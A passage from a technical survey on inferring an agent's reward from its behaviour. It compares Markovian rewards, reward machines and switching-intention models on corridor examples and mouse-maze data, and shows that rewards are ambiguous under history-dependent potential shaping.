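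With λ fitted, the coffee reward machine beats the table of probabilities by 2.4 nats, or odds of about 11 to 1, because one number accounts for both frequencies. This is modest evidence for a delivery reward, provided the observer thought of that reward in advance. An observer who instead picked the machine from the roughly ten million candidates with three nodes should include a penalty for the search, and a uniform prior over the candidates subtracts 16 nats. Data from the other cells would provide a stronger test, because the same λ implies that the agent moves back to the hallway with probability 0.70 from the coffee machine's cell and 0.65 from the office without coffee, whereas a table needs a new parameter for each.

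Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) made this kind of comparison in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if a direct mapping from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. Their test system moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the device model, the system chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, with a separate set of probabilities for each of 24 contexts. In the agent model, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, making errors at an unknown rate. The researchers averaged over the device model's probabilities and the agent model's error rate, then applied Bayes' rule with equal prior odds.

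| Trajectory | Log-likelihood as a device | Log-likelihood as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | −83.5 | −72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | −64.5 | −92.1 (fixed goal), −30.3 (changing goal) |
| Moves at random | −141.6 | −144.1 |

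The device model uses the last move, so it is a simple history-dependent policy without a reward. The fixed-goal model uses a Markovian reward on the system's position. When the system changed direction halfway, the device model fit much better than the fixed-goal model, and an observer comparing only these two would have concluded that the system had no goal. A model that allowed the goal to change during the episode fit better than the device model. Leaving out history-dependent objectives can therefore be as misleading as leaving out policies without a reward.

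The comparison is informative because Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify a system as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal, as with a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe.

### Prediction after the environment changes

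Kenton and colleagues propose defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This suggests a test that can distinguish between models that fit equally well. The observer fits each model in the original environment, changes the transition probabilities, and checks which model predicts the new behaviour without refitting.

Suppose someone rewires the corridor agent's controls so that the command "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left. For an agent that wants to deliver coffee, this only swaps the names of the commands, so once it has learned of the change, it should give the command "left" in the hallway with probability 0.88 when it has coffee. An agent with a fixed table of commands would still give it with probability 0.1. If the agent gives the command "left" on nine of the next ten visits with coffee, that result is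 about 40 million times as likely under the delivery reward as under the fixed table.

A habit might instead concern destinations, such as "head for the office when carrying coffee", and would then survive the rewiring as a goal would. Walling off the office would distinguish the habit from the goal. A maximum-entropy agent that can no longer deliver anything has no reason to prefer either direction and goes right half the time, while an agent with the habit still heads towards the office 90% of the time. The observer thus has to choose a change that affects whether the goal can be achieved but leaves the habit's cues in place.

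The observer must also settle on a reward before the environment changes. The reward λ log π doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it predicts the same policy in every environment, just as the table does. If the observer may refit afterwards, the choice of reward is still limited, because Cao and colleagues proved that at most one reward, up to an added constant, can explain an agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments. For an agent whose choices never change, that reward is λ log π, which rewards the agent for its actions regardless of their outcomes. Cao and colleagues relate the need to predict behaviour in a new environment to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when the conditions they face change.

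Kenton and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning agent's policy is usually frozen after training, so it won't adapt to new transitions unless somebody retrains it. Their definition counts the training process and the policy together as an agent, but generally not the policy alone. If the observer retrains the agent, a successful prediction may show what the training process rewards. Without retraining, the test is informative only if the policy can detect the new transitions and has learned to respond to them.

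Even an agent that responds may have unexpected beliefs about its new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned the effects of two treatments exactly. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease are consistent with everything the AI has done and observed, but they disagree about which treatment is better for these patients. Nobody can tell from the record which model the AI has learned. A prediction may therefore fail because of a mistake about the agent's beliefs rather than its reward. The paper's theorem implies that predictions are generally safer when the new condition was already common in the original environment.

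Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed the transitions in a grid that a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it collected the key in 17% of runs. A model with a fixed routine of fetching the key first would have collected it every time, so GPT-OSS-20B evidently responded to the change. A reward for reaching the goal alone doesn't fully explain its behaviour either, since 75% of its non-optimal moves without the door took it towards the useless key. Arghal and colleagues warn that failures can also come from limited ability, which may look like the absence of a goal when only behaviour is measured.

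### Assumptions about rationality

The last two rows of the corridor table differ only in λ. The coffee machine beats the table without a reward by 2.4 if the observer fits λ, but loses by 1.8 if the observer assumes λ = 0.1. Assuming the wrong level of rationality can therefore make an agent with a reward look like an agent without one.

A high temperature can also hide history dependence. At the final temperature of 300 that Topper and colleagues used, the gain of 55.1 in the corridor would shrink to 0.18, which is less than their prior's penalty for a single extra change of node.

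Variation in rationality can produce the opposite error. Suppose a record combines two agents with the same Markovian reward, and in some state the careful agent takes the better action with probability 0.9 and the careless one with probability 0.6. If they contribute equally, the overall frequency is 0.75. After one good choice in that state, the probability that the same agent makes another is 0.78, and after a bad choice it is 0.66. Past choices help predict the next one because they are evidence of which agent is acting. A history-dependent reward would therefore fit this record better than a single Markovian reward with a single λ, although neither agent's reward depends on history.

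MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, deal with the problem by fitting the level of rationality. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/m) ) ].

Here U is a utility function, π_β is the policy of a maximum-entropy agent that pursues U with rationality β, and m is the number of actions. MEG measures how much better this policy predicts the observed actions than random choice does.

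In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has the maximum MEG of 0.69. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the value of the cheese would improve the average log-probability for this mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though nothing about the mouse had changed. A Markovian or history-dependent reward would gain the same advantage over the other if it allowed larger values. Fitting β separately for each reward removes this advantage. On the MEG scale, the delivery reward scores 0.28 per visit to the corridor's hallway, and a single memoryless probability scores 0.005.

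MEG has no penalty for complexity, so expanding the class of utility functions never lowers the score. MacDermott and colleagues instead restrict what the utility may depend on. They exclude the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its actions.

Even then, the utility function that fits best may not be the true one. In a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges and computed optimal policies. The score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The best score over all utility functions stayed high, because the policies always led to the nearest goal squares, which is also how an agent with a narrower goal would behave.

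### The choice of state and tests of Markov order

If the observer adds "carrying coffee" to the state, the memoryless model also reaches −82.5, and the comparison no longer shows that the behaviour depends on history. The wrong summary of history can also hide this dependence. For example, splitting the visits by day of the week would probably leave about 55% right turns in each group and barely improve the fit.

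Singer and colleagues found that the best model depended on how they defined a state. When each state was a web page, the penalties for complexity outweighed the gains of higher-order chains, and a memoryless model was the practical choice. When they replaced each page with its topic, chains of order two or three did best on all three datasets. The page-level result is weak evidence that readers have no memory, because there were too many pages for the amount of data. The topic-level result may partly result from merging pages, since earlier topics can indicate which page within the current topic a reader is on.

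Statisticians have developed tests of the Markov property for sequential decisions, but these tests concern the environment. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test whether earlier states and actions help to predict the next state once the current state and action are known. They train one model to predict forwards in time and another to predict backwards, and check whether the two models' errors are correlated. If the process is Markovian, the expected product of the errors is zero as long as either model is correct. When the test rejects a state description, they add another past time step to it and test again.

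They applied this test to hourly records of six patients with type 1 diabetes. At a threshold of 0.01, the test rejected the first three orders and accepted the fourth, with a p-value of 0.068. A treatment policy based on four time steps also had the highest estimated value of the ten they compared.

The test cannot show whether an agent's policy depends on history, because Shi and colleagues assume that actions depend only on the current state. It is still a useful preliminary check, because if the recorded state doesn't make the transitions Markovian, an agent with a Markovian reward defined on the full state may well seem to act on history.

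Applying a test of this kind to the sequence of state-action pairs would not solve the problem. In the corridor, an agent in the hallway has coffee exactly when its previous cell was the coffee machine. The previous pair therefore contains everything that affects its next choice, and the sequence of pairs is a first-order Markov chain even though the policy on cells depends on history. The observer has to check instead whether the past helps to predict the action once the current state is known.

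Later work has improved the tests, but they still check for the same property. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) develops a version for time series that uses deep generative models. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that testing one order after another does not converge to the true order, because a test with a threshold of 0.01 rejects the true order about 1% of the time, however much data there is. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that tests based on forward and backward prediction cannot detect every violation. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. It first removes whatever the current observation can predict, then measures how well past observations explain what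 is left. An observer could use the same two steps with actions in place of observations, but a high score would again show only that the policy depends on history.

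## Mice in a maze: comparisons on animal behaviour

Most of the agents described so far ran in simulations whose designers knew the true reward. Mice are a harder test because nobody knows exactly what they want. Several research groups have fitted reward models to records of the same mice in the same maze, and some used held-out data to compare models with different kinds of history dependence.

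### The labyrinth data

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected the records for *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Twenty mice moved freely through a dark maze for seven hours. The maze is a binary tree. Its centre connects to the home cage, and its corridors keep splitting in two until they reach dead ends, six moves from the centre. This gives 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 locations.

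*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) describes the two cohorts. Ten mice were short of water and could drink at a port in one of the dead ends. The other ten were not short of water and had no access to the port. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that stayed there after drinking gained nothing for a while.

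The thirsty mice typically run to the port, drink, and then explore or go home. At a junction on the route, they tend to turn towards the port before drinking and away from it afterwards. In a record of locations and moves, this looks like the coffee agent's change of direction in the hallway.

Later papers divide the record into trajectories in two ways. Ashwood and colleagues' dataset, which other groups have reused, has 200 trajectories of 22 steps. Each step lasts one second, so a mouse can get water at most once per trajectory. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work of this kind used similar trajectories that researchers had grouped in advance. Ke and colleagues instead divided the thirsty mice's full record into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, giving 119,000 steps instead of 4,400.

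### How SWIRL models a change of goal

Ke and colleagues call their method SWIRL, for "switching inverse reinforcement learning". It assumes that the mouse is always in one of a few hidden modes, such as seeking water or going home, and that each mode has its own reward. At every step:

1. The mouse acts as a maximum-entropy agent with the reward r_z of its present mode z. This reward may depend on its last L locations, where L is the length of the window.
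2. The move takes the mouse to its next location.
3. The mode changes to z′ with probability P(z′ | z, s), which depends on the present mode z and the location s.

The probability of a trajectory together with a sequence of modes is therefore a product over steps. Apart from the starting probabilities, each step contributes

P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) · P(z_t | z_{t−1}, s_{t−1}) · π_{z_t}(a_t | s_{t−L+1}, …, s_t).

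Because the modes are hidden, Ke and colleagues fit the model by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current reward estimates to compute each mode's soft Q-values and policy, and then the probability of each mode at each step given the whole trajectory. The second adjusts the rewards and switching probabilities to make the recorded behaviour more probable, weighting each action's contribution to a mode by that mode's probability. With a window of two, fitting takes 50 to 100 rounds, or less than half an hour on one graphics processor.

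A mode resembles a node of a reward machine, but labels determine the machine's node with certainty, while a SWIRL mode changes at random. An agent with a reward machine also plans for the change of node, whereas SWIRL computes each mode's Q-values as if the mode would last for ever. A mouse modelled by SWIRL therefore takes no account, on its way to the port, of what it will want after drinking.

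If the switching probabilities don't depend on location and the history window is one step, SWIRL reduces to the method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu et al., 2024). That method's rewards are all Markovian and its switching is a memoryless chain, yet it predicts history-dependent behaviour. Suppose a mouse turns towards the port with probability 0.9 in one mode and 0.1 in the other, the modes are equally common, and the mouse stays in its current mode at each step with probability 0.9. The next move is then towards the port with probability 0.76 if the last move was towards it, and 0.24 if the last move was away. The last move helps predict the next because it is evidence of the mouse's hidden mode, as in the mixed record of a careful and a careless agent.

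### Held-out likelihoods

Ke and colleagues compared four versions of SWIRL, combining a window of one or two with switching that did or did not depend on location. They also fitted a single Markovian reward by maximum-entropy IRL. In each dataset, they trained on 80% of the trajectories and computed the log-likelihood of the rest. They present the values in plots, so the table gives only their ranking.

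| Dataset | Trajectories | Modes | Windows tried | Held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated 5 × 5 grid | 200 of 500 steps | 2 | 1 and 2 | Highest with a window of two and location-dependent switching |
| Maze | 238 of 500 steps | 3 (2 to 5 tried) | 1 to 4 | Higher with location-dependent switching; highest with a window of four |
| Empty arena | 159 of 300 steps | 5 | 1 and 2 | Highest with a window of one and state-dependent switching |

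In the grid, the simulated mouse alternated between a reward for being at home and a reward for water. It received the water reward for arriving at the water cell from elsewhere and for leaving it, to imitate a port that gives one drink per visit. All four versions of SWIRL did better than the single-reward model, but only the full version recovered the rewards accurately. The full version has the same structure as the simulated mouse, so the experiment shows that the fitting procedure works when the model is correct. Ke and colleagues did not report the reverse test, in which the true rewards depend only on the current location and a longer window should not help.

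In the maze, the full version with three modes inferred one reward for the water port, one for the centre and one for exploring elsewhere. In its water-seeking segments, mice visited the port near the end. Simpler versions switched modes rapidly and produced some water-seeking segments in which the mouse never visited the port. Adding a fourth mode raised the likelihood but mainly split exploration in two, so Ke and colleagues kept three.

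They used trajectories from only ten mice, about 24 per mouse. If they divided the trajectories at random, almost every mouse would appear in both the training and the test set. The scores would then measure how well a model predicts more behaviour from the same mice, and a mode could partly reflect differences between individuals.

### What a longer window adds

The improvement from a window of one to a window of two does not show that the mice act on history. In both the grid and the maze, Ke and colleagues write the reward as r(s_{t−1}, s_t), a function of the previous and present locations. Within a mode, the soft Q-value is then

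Q_soft(s_{t−1}, s_t, a) = r(s_{t−1}, s_t) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s_t, a) V(s_t, s′).

The first term is the same for every action, so it cancels, as it did in the corridor, and the second does not contain s_{t−1}. The mouse's choice within a mode therefore depends only on its current position. The reward depends only on the move from s_{t−1} to s_t, so it is a Markovian reward R(s, a, s′). In the grid, for example, a mouse in water mode does best to step onto the water cell from any neighbouring cell and to step off whenever it is there, which requires no memory.

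With a window of one, the reward ignores the action, which restricts the policy just as the log-odds equations restricted the corridor agent. A window of two adds a second location, so the reward can depend on the move, and a version of λ log π can then reproduce any pattern of moves that depends on location alone. The better fit with a window of two is therefore evidence against rewards that ignore the move. Ke and colleagues' general definition also lets the reward depend on the present action, which would allow real history dependence with a window of two, but the rewards they report for the grid and the maze have no such term.

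For rewards of this form, choices within a mode can depend on an earlier location only if the window is at least three. Ke and colleagues found that windows of three and four predicted the held-out maze data better than a window of two, which is their best evidence that history matters within a mode. They suggest that a mouse that does not know the whole maze relies on where it has recently been. Direction of travel could also explain the result. The previous location shows which way the mouse is facing, so it would help predict the moves of a mouse that dislikes turning round.

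Neither explanation involves drinking. A window of length four covers only the last three moves, but a mouse makes six moves to return from the port to the centre. By then, only SWIRL's hidden mode can still retain information about the drink.

### Mice in an empty arena

In the third dataset, from Markowitz and colleagues (2023), mice wandered around an empty arena while a depth camera recorded them. Software had divided the recordings into short behaviours, or "syllables", such as grooming and sniffing. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most frequent syllables and merged repeats. They treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action.

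The inferred rewards are for transitions between syllables, so a window of two would let the mouse's choice depend on the previous syllable as well as the current one. This comparison therefore tests for history dependence within a mode, and the shorter window did better. Ke and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the behaviour is Markovian, but they also suspect that merging repeats distorted the time between syllables and hid any dependence on history. If so, the result is weak evidence on whether the mice's rewards are Markovian.

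Ke and colleagues also fitted two models without rewards, in which each mode has a table of probabilities for the next syllable. All four versions of SWIRL predicted the held-out data better, and they conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour. But a reward on transitions can reproduce any such table, so in each mode SWIRL with a window of one allows the same policies as a table. Its better predictions must therefore come from the fitting procedure, for example from how it treats rare transitions, and are not evidence that the mice pursue a reward.

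Dopamine recordings from the same mice provide a check on the inferred rewards that is separate from the behavioural data. In two of the five modes, the inferred rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with average dopamine fluctuations. These correlations, which Ke and colleagues single out as relatively high, modestly support those two reward maps.

### A clock and a two-node machine

Ashwood and colleagues explain the change in the mice's behaviour with a reward that varies over time,

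r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s).

Each u_k is a fixed map of rewards over the maze, and the weight α_{k,t} determines how much that map counts at step t. The weights change gradually, following a random walk with small increments. With two maps and 22 steps, the model has 298 parameters, compared with 2,794 for a separate reward at every location and step. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and the weights, and held-out likelihood determines the number of maps. For the thirsty mice, the algorithm found a "water" map and a "home" map.

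All trajectories share the same weights, so the reward depends on the time since the trajectory began, not on whether the mouse has drunk. Ashwood and colleagues tested the model on held-out trajectories against random choice and two versions of IRL that assume a fixed reward. These comparisons can show that a changing reward predicts better than a fixed one, but not what makes the reward change.

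*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* uses the same 200 trajectories. Shehab and colleagues labelled the port w, the centre h and every other location i. They allowed at most two nodes and applied their method for finite data, with a threshold of 0.001 for negative examples. The method returned a single reward machine with two nodes. They interpret it as describing a mouse that first seeks water and, after drinking, explores or goes home.

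The bound prevented the search from finding a third node, such as one that separates exploring from going home. The data would also have made further nodes hard to detect. With four actions and this threshold, even two completely different policies need at least 21 visits to the same location after each history to count as a negative example. In their main text, Shehab and colleagues do not compare the machine's likelihood with that of a Markovian reward.

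They also required the machine to be non-stuttering. Nearly every location has the label i, and a run of these labels cannot advance the machine, however long it lasts, so the requirement rules out a clock in advance. Ashwood and colleagues' model of the same 200 trajectories cannot represent a drink, so each analysis rules out the other's explanation by assumption.

The choice between them depends on how much the drinking times vary. Suppose that at some junction the mice turn towards the port with probability 0.9 before drinking and 0.1 afterwards. If every mouse drinks at step 10, the clock predicts as well as the memory. If half of the mice at the junction have drunk by step 10 and half have not, the clock's best prediction at that step is a probability of 0.5. Its average log-probability is −0.69, compared with −0.33 for the memory, and 20 such moves would favour the memory by about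 1,600 to 1. Selecting similar trajectories in advance removes some of the variation that makes this comparison possible.

### Learned switching between intentions

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a Markovian reward for each intention (its term for a mode), so only the switching between intentions depends on history. A small recurrent neural network processes the trajectory step by step and gives each intention a weight. The method, PRISM, therefore has no fixed history window and can in principle respond to a drink taken hundreds of steps earlier.

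PRISM was first tested on a simulated agent that may give up on its goal after running into barriers. After c collisions, the chance of giving up is 0.15c, capped at 0.9. PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood, but Zhu and colleagues' memoryless chain came close even though it cannot count collisions. Models with similar likelihoods can therefore make different assumptions about what makes an agent give up on its goal.

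On the 238 maze trajectories, with three intentions, PRISM scored −0.65 and SWIRL with a window of two scored −0.73. These are evidently averages per step, since choosing uniformly at random among four actions would score −1.39. A single Markovian reward on locations and actions scored −0.87. That reward can reproduce any policy that depends only on location, so the gap of 0.14 between it and SWIRL is a useful measure of how much history helps. Over a trajectory of 500 steps, the gap adds up to about 70 nats, so the mice's moves clearly depend on more than their present location.

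PRISM's further advantage over SWIRL is harder to interpret. Within an intention, its rewards allow the same policies as SWIRL with a window of two, so the difference should reflect better switching between intentions. But the network that weights the intentions takes the mouse's current action as input, along with its location. If the test score uses these weights, the prediction already uses the move it is supposed to predict. For example, if a mouse turns left or right at random, a forecast made before the move cannot have an average log-likelihood above −0.69. A network with one intention for each direction could use the move to select the matching intention and score close to 0.

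Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid switching in the maze, which limits this effect but may not remove it. The score keeps rising with the number of intentions, reaching −0.52 with six. On videos of a robot arm under human control, where they set the penalties to zero, it rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six and showed no sign of levelling off. Either a rich set of real intentions or a network with access to the answer could produce this pattern.

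Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, first use an existing algorithm to divide the mice's trajectories into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration. They then build a reward for each behaviour from a shared set of motifs, which are patterns of movement learned from the transitions. Most motifs were used mainly for one of the three behaviours. Because the segments are fixed before the rewards are fitted, the maze results do not test what makes a mouse change its goal.

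### Four explanations for leaving the port

Four models can each explain why a mouse seeks water and then stops: a reward that depends on past drinking, a reward that changes over time, a hidden motive, and a Markovian reward that depends on location and thirst. The published comparisons provide more evidence about some of these models than others.

| Work | What makes the reward change | Compared on held-out maze data with |
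|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Time since the trajectory began | Random choice and fixed rewards |
| Shehab and colleagues | Visits to labelled places | No likelihood comparison in the main text |
| Ke and colleagues | A hidden mode, with or without influence from location | A fixed reward, and SWIRL with other windows and switching rules |
| Sheng and colleagues | An intention chosen from the record so far | Fixed rewards and SWIRL |

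Among the switching models, the one whose hidden motive changes regardless of location fits worst. In the maze, Ke and colleagues got a higher held-out likelihood when they let switching depend on location. The clock in Ashwood and colleagues' model cannot explain the 500-step trajectories well either, because the trajectories don't start at a fixed point relative to a trip to the port. A clock that restarts at each drink might still explain them.

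Location-dependent switching could mean either that the mouse remembers the drink or that drinking changes its motive. If the water mode always ended at the port and never anywhere else, it would match the first node of a two-node machine. If it only tended to end there, a hidden motive would describe it better. The fitted switching probabilities could help distinguish these cases, but Ke and colleagues discuss the segments instead.

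In the fourth explanation, the mouse has a thirst variable that equals 1 until it drinks and 0 afterwards. A Markovian reward function of location and thirst is then defined on the same states as the product MDP of the maze and a machine that records whether the mouse has drunk. The two explanations predict the same behaviour, so behavioural data cannot distinguish them. If thirst instead builds up gradually, the fourth explanation makes a distinct prediction, that a mouse is more likely to head for the port the longer it has gone without water.

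None of these papers reports fitting such a model. The Markovian models they compare against use only location, although time since the last drink is an obvious variable to add. Ke and colleagues justify location-dependent switching by reasoning that a mouse far from the port has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again, so they are using location as a proxy for time since drinking. Until someone includes that time in the state, the maze results show only that location is an inadequate state for a single Markovian reward.

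The port's 90-second limit offers another test. A mouse that returns too soon reaches the same location and produces the same label w, but gets no water. If thirst drives its behaviour, it should still want water afterwards. A machine that reads only locations would change node as if the mouse had drunk. A mouse that finds the port dry may also learn that waiting there is pointless, so the comparison would need some care.

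Shehab, Ke and Sheng and their colleagues all analysed only the water-restricted mice. The ten unrestricted mice could serve as a control. A mouse that enters a dead end has to come out again, so for the next few moves it will tend to head away from that dead end whether or not it drank there. If the unrestricted mice change direction in the same way after visiting the place where the restricted mice had their water port, the shape of the maze explains part of the apparent memory of drinking.

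## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

A control group could show how much of the mice's behaviour comes from the shape of the maze, but some questions about their rewards would remain however many mice the researchers recorded. Suppose that the agent is a perfect maximum-entropy agent and that the observer knows the environment, the discount factor, the agent's complete policy and λ. This removes any uncertainty due to noise, small samples or the agent's limitations. Many different rewards still fit the policy, and some of them depend on history even when the agent ignores it.

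### What a single policy leaves open

The formula of Cao and colleagues that gives the reward values of a machine also describes the ambiguity of Markovian rewards on states and actions. For a policy π that gives every action a positive probability and any function V of the state, exactly one reward has π as its optimal policy and V as its soft value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

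We can check that this reward works by adding the discounted value of the next state to it, which gives Q_soft(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s). Because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, λ log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s, a) / λ) equals V(s). V therefore satisfies the soft recursion, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, and these Q-values give the policy π.

The policy shows how far apart the Q-values of two actions in the same state are, but not how much of each Q-value is immediate reward and how much comes from later states. In the corridor, there are six rewards but only three free probabilities in the policy. The three values of V account for the other three degrees of freedom.

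Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well. They identify two changes to a reward that leave a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour the same. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where the "potential" Φ can be any function of the state. Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if every move has a 10% chance of slipping, a reward of 10 for each slip has the same average as a reward of 1 for each move, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the agent is rewarded for slipping or for moving.

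Skalse and Abate prove that nothing else is ambiguous for Boltzmann and maximum-entropy agents. Two rewards lead to the same policy if and only if these changes, alone or together, turn one into the other. An agent that is merely optimal reveals less:

| Agent | Changes to the reward that leave its policy the same | What its policy determines in this environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann or maximum-entropy | Potential shaping and redistribution | How the reward ranks all policies by return |
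| Optimal, choosing among all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | Which policies are optimal |

For a maximum-entropy agent, all the rewards consistent with its behaviour rank policies in the same order. We can therefore use any of them to train another agent in the same environment, but we cannot tell which one describes what the first agent values.

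### Shaping with a function of history

The same construction works if the potential depends on the whole history. Let h be the history so far and h′ the history one step later, and add

F(h, h′) = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

to the reward, where Φ is a bounded function of history. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γᵗ [ γΦ(h_{t+1}) − Φ(h_t) ] = γᵀΦ(h_T) − Φ(h₀),

because all the terms in between cancel. Since Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(h_T) tends to zero as T grows. Only −Φ(h₀) remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect it. The addition therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the optimal policy stays the same with or without an entropy bonus. Starting the sum at a later history h lowers the Q-values of all actions there by Φ(h), so Boltzmann probabilities do not change either. If episodes end, Φ must be zero at the end, or the agent has a reason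 to end the episode in one way rather than another.

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses potentials of this kind to speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a proof by Behboudian and colleagues that one method of converting arbitrary rewards into potential-based form fails, because it preserves only the first action of a trajectory.

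In the coffee task, let Φ be 1 while the agent has coffee in hand and 0 otherwise:

| Event | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Each further step with coffee in hand | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delivers the coffee | 1 | 0 |

An agent that takes the direct route still earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81. An observer cannot tell from its behaviour whether it wants to deliver coffee or likes picking coffee up and dislikes holding it.

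Shaping can also assign a history-dependent reward to an agent that ignores history. Suppose the agent moves around the corridor indefinitely and a machine with two nodes records which end the agent last visited. This machine starts in the first node, enters the second when the agent reaches the coffee machine and returns to the first when the agent reaches the office. Let Φ be 0 in the first node and 10 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the second node, −1 for each further step there, −10 for leaving it and 0 for staying in the first.

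| Path from the hallway | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Never visits the coffee machine | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Goes to the coffee machine and never to the office | 9, −1, −1, −1, … | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Goes to the coffee machine, then to the office, and never back to the coffee machine | 9, −1, −10, 0, 0, … | 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0 |

The rewards along every other infinite path from the first node also add up to zero. The reward is not Markovian on the cells, since a move from the hallway to the coffee machine has a reward of 9 in one node and −1 in the other. Yet a maximum-entropy agent with this reward goes left or right with equal probability in every cell, just as it would with no reward. Adding this reward to any Markovian reward does not change the Markovian reward's stationary policy.

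A stationary policy therefore does not prove that the agent's reward is Markovian. The reward could still depend on history, even when there are no negative examples to rule out a Markovian reward.

This result concerns the optimal policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. An algorithm that stores one Q-value for each cell and move would receive a reward of 9 for a move on one occasion and −1 for the same move on another, and could learn a different policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that when a potential uses extra information, any claim that shaping preserves the optimal policy has to refer to a state or history that contains this information.

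### The preference for the smallest machine

Most methods, including that of Shehab and colleagues, choose the smallest machine that fits. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, use the same rule for a learner that sees the rewards. They look for moves that received different rewards on different occasions, and explain the differences with the fewest nodes and then the fewest transitions between them. They acknowledge that many machines would fit, and prefer small ones because they are simple and easy to interpret. Simplicity makes the result more useful to a reader, but it is not evidence about the agent.

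More data cannot supply that evidence. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this for models of environments whose dynamics depend on history. If two models give the same probability to everything that can happen under a fixed policy, their likelihoods cancel, and the odds between them stay at their prior value however large the sample. The same is true of rewards that produce the same behaviour. An observer who starts with even odds between the delivery reward and its shaped version will still have even odds after a million deliveries.

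The preference for small machines must therefore rest on a prior belief that agents usually have simple rewards. Training practice gives some reason to doubt this, since programmers add shaping rewards because these don't change the optimal policy. If an agent trained with history-dependent shaping reaches that policy, the smallest machine will describe the original task and leave out the shaping rewards the agent received. It is therefore the wrong answer if the observer wants to know the training reward rather than the task. A preference for simplicity is even less reliable when the agent may also make systematic mistakes. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that it then allows degenerate explanations.

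### Transitions and nodes that leave no trace

Reward machines add further ambiguity because they specify what happens for every combination of node and label, and the environment may never produce some of these combinations. Suppose a reward machine for the corridor has a node that it enters at the coffee machine and leaves at the next different label. From the coffee machine, the agent can only stay put or go to the hallway, so the reward machine never reads the office label in this node. The entry for that combination could therefore lead to any node and give any reward without changing the agent's behaviour. If someone built a door between the coffee machine and the office, reward machines that had been equivalent would predict different behaviour.

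Two nodes can also be indistinguishable because the agent behaves identically in both. This happened in a block-stacking task in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, where one configuration of the blocks is forbidden. The true machine has four nodes: the start, "first configuration built", success and failure. If the agent builds the two required configurations in order, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden configuration, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After success or failure, the agent's actions don't affect its reward, so it moves blocks at random in both nodes.

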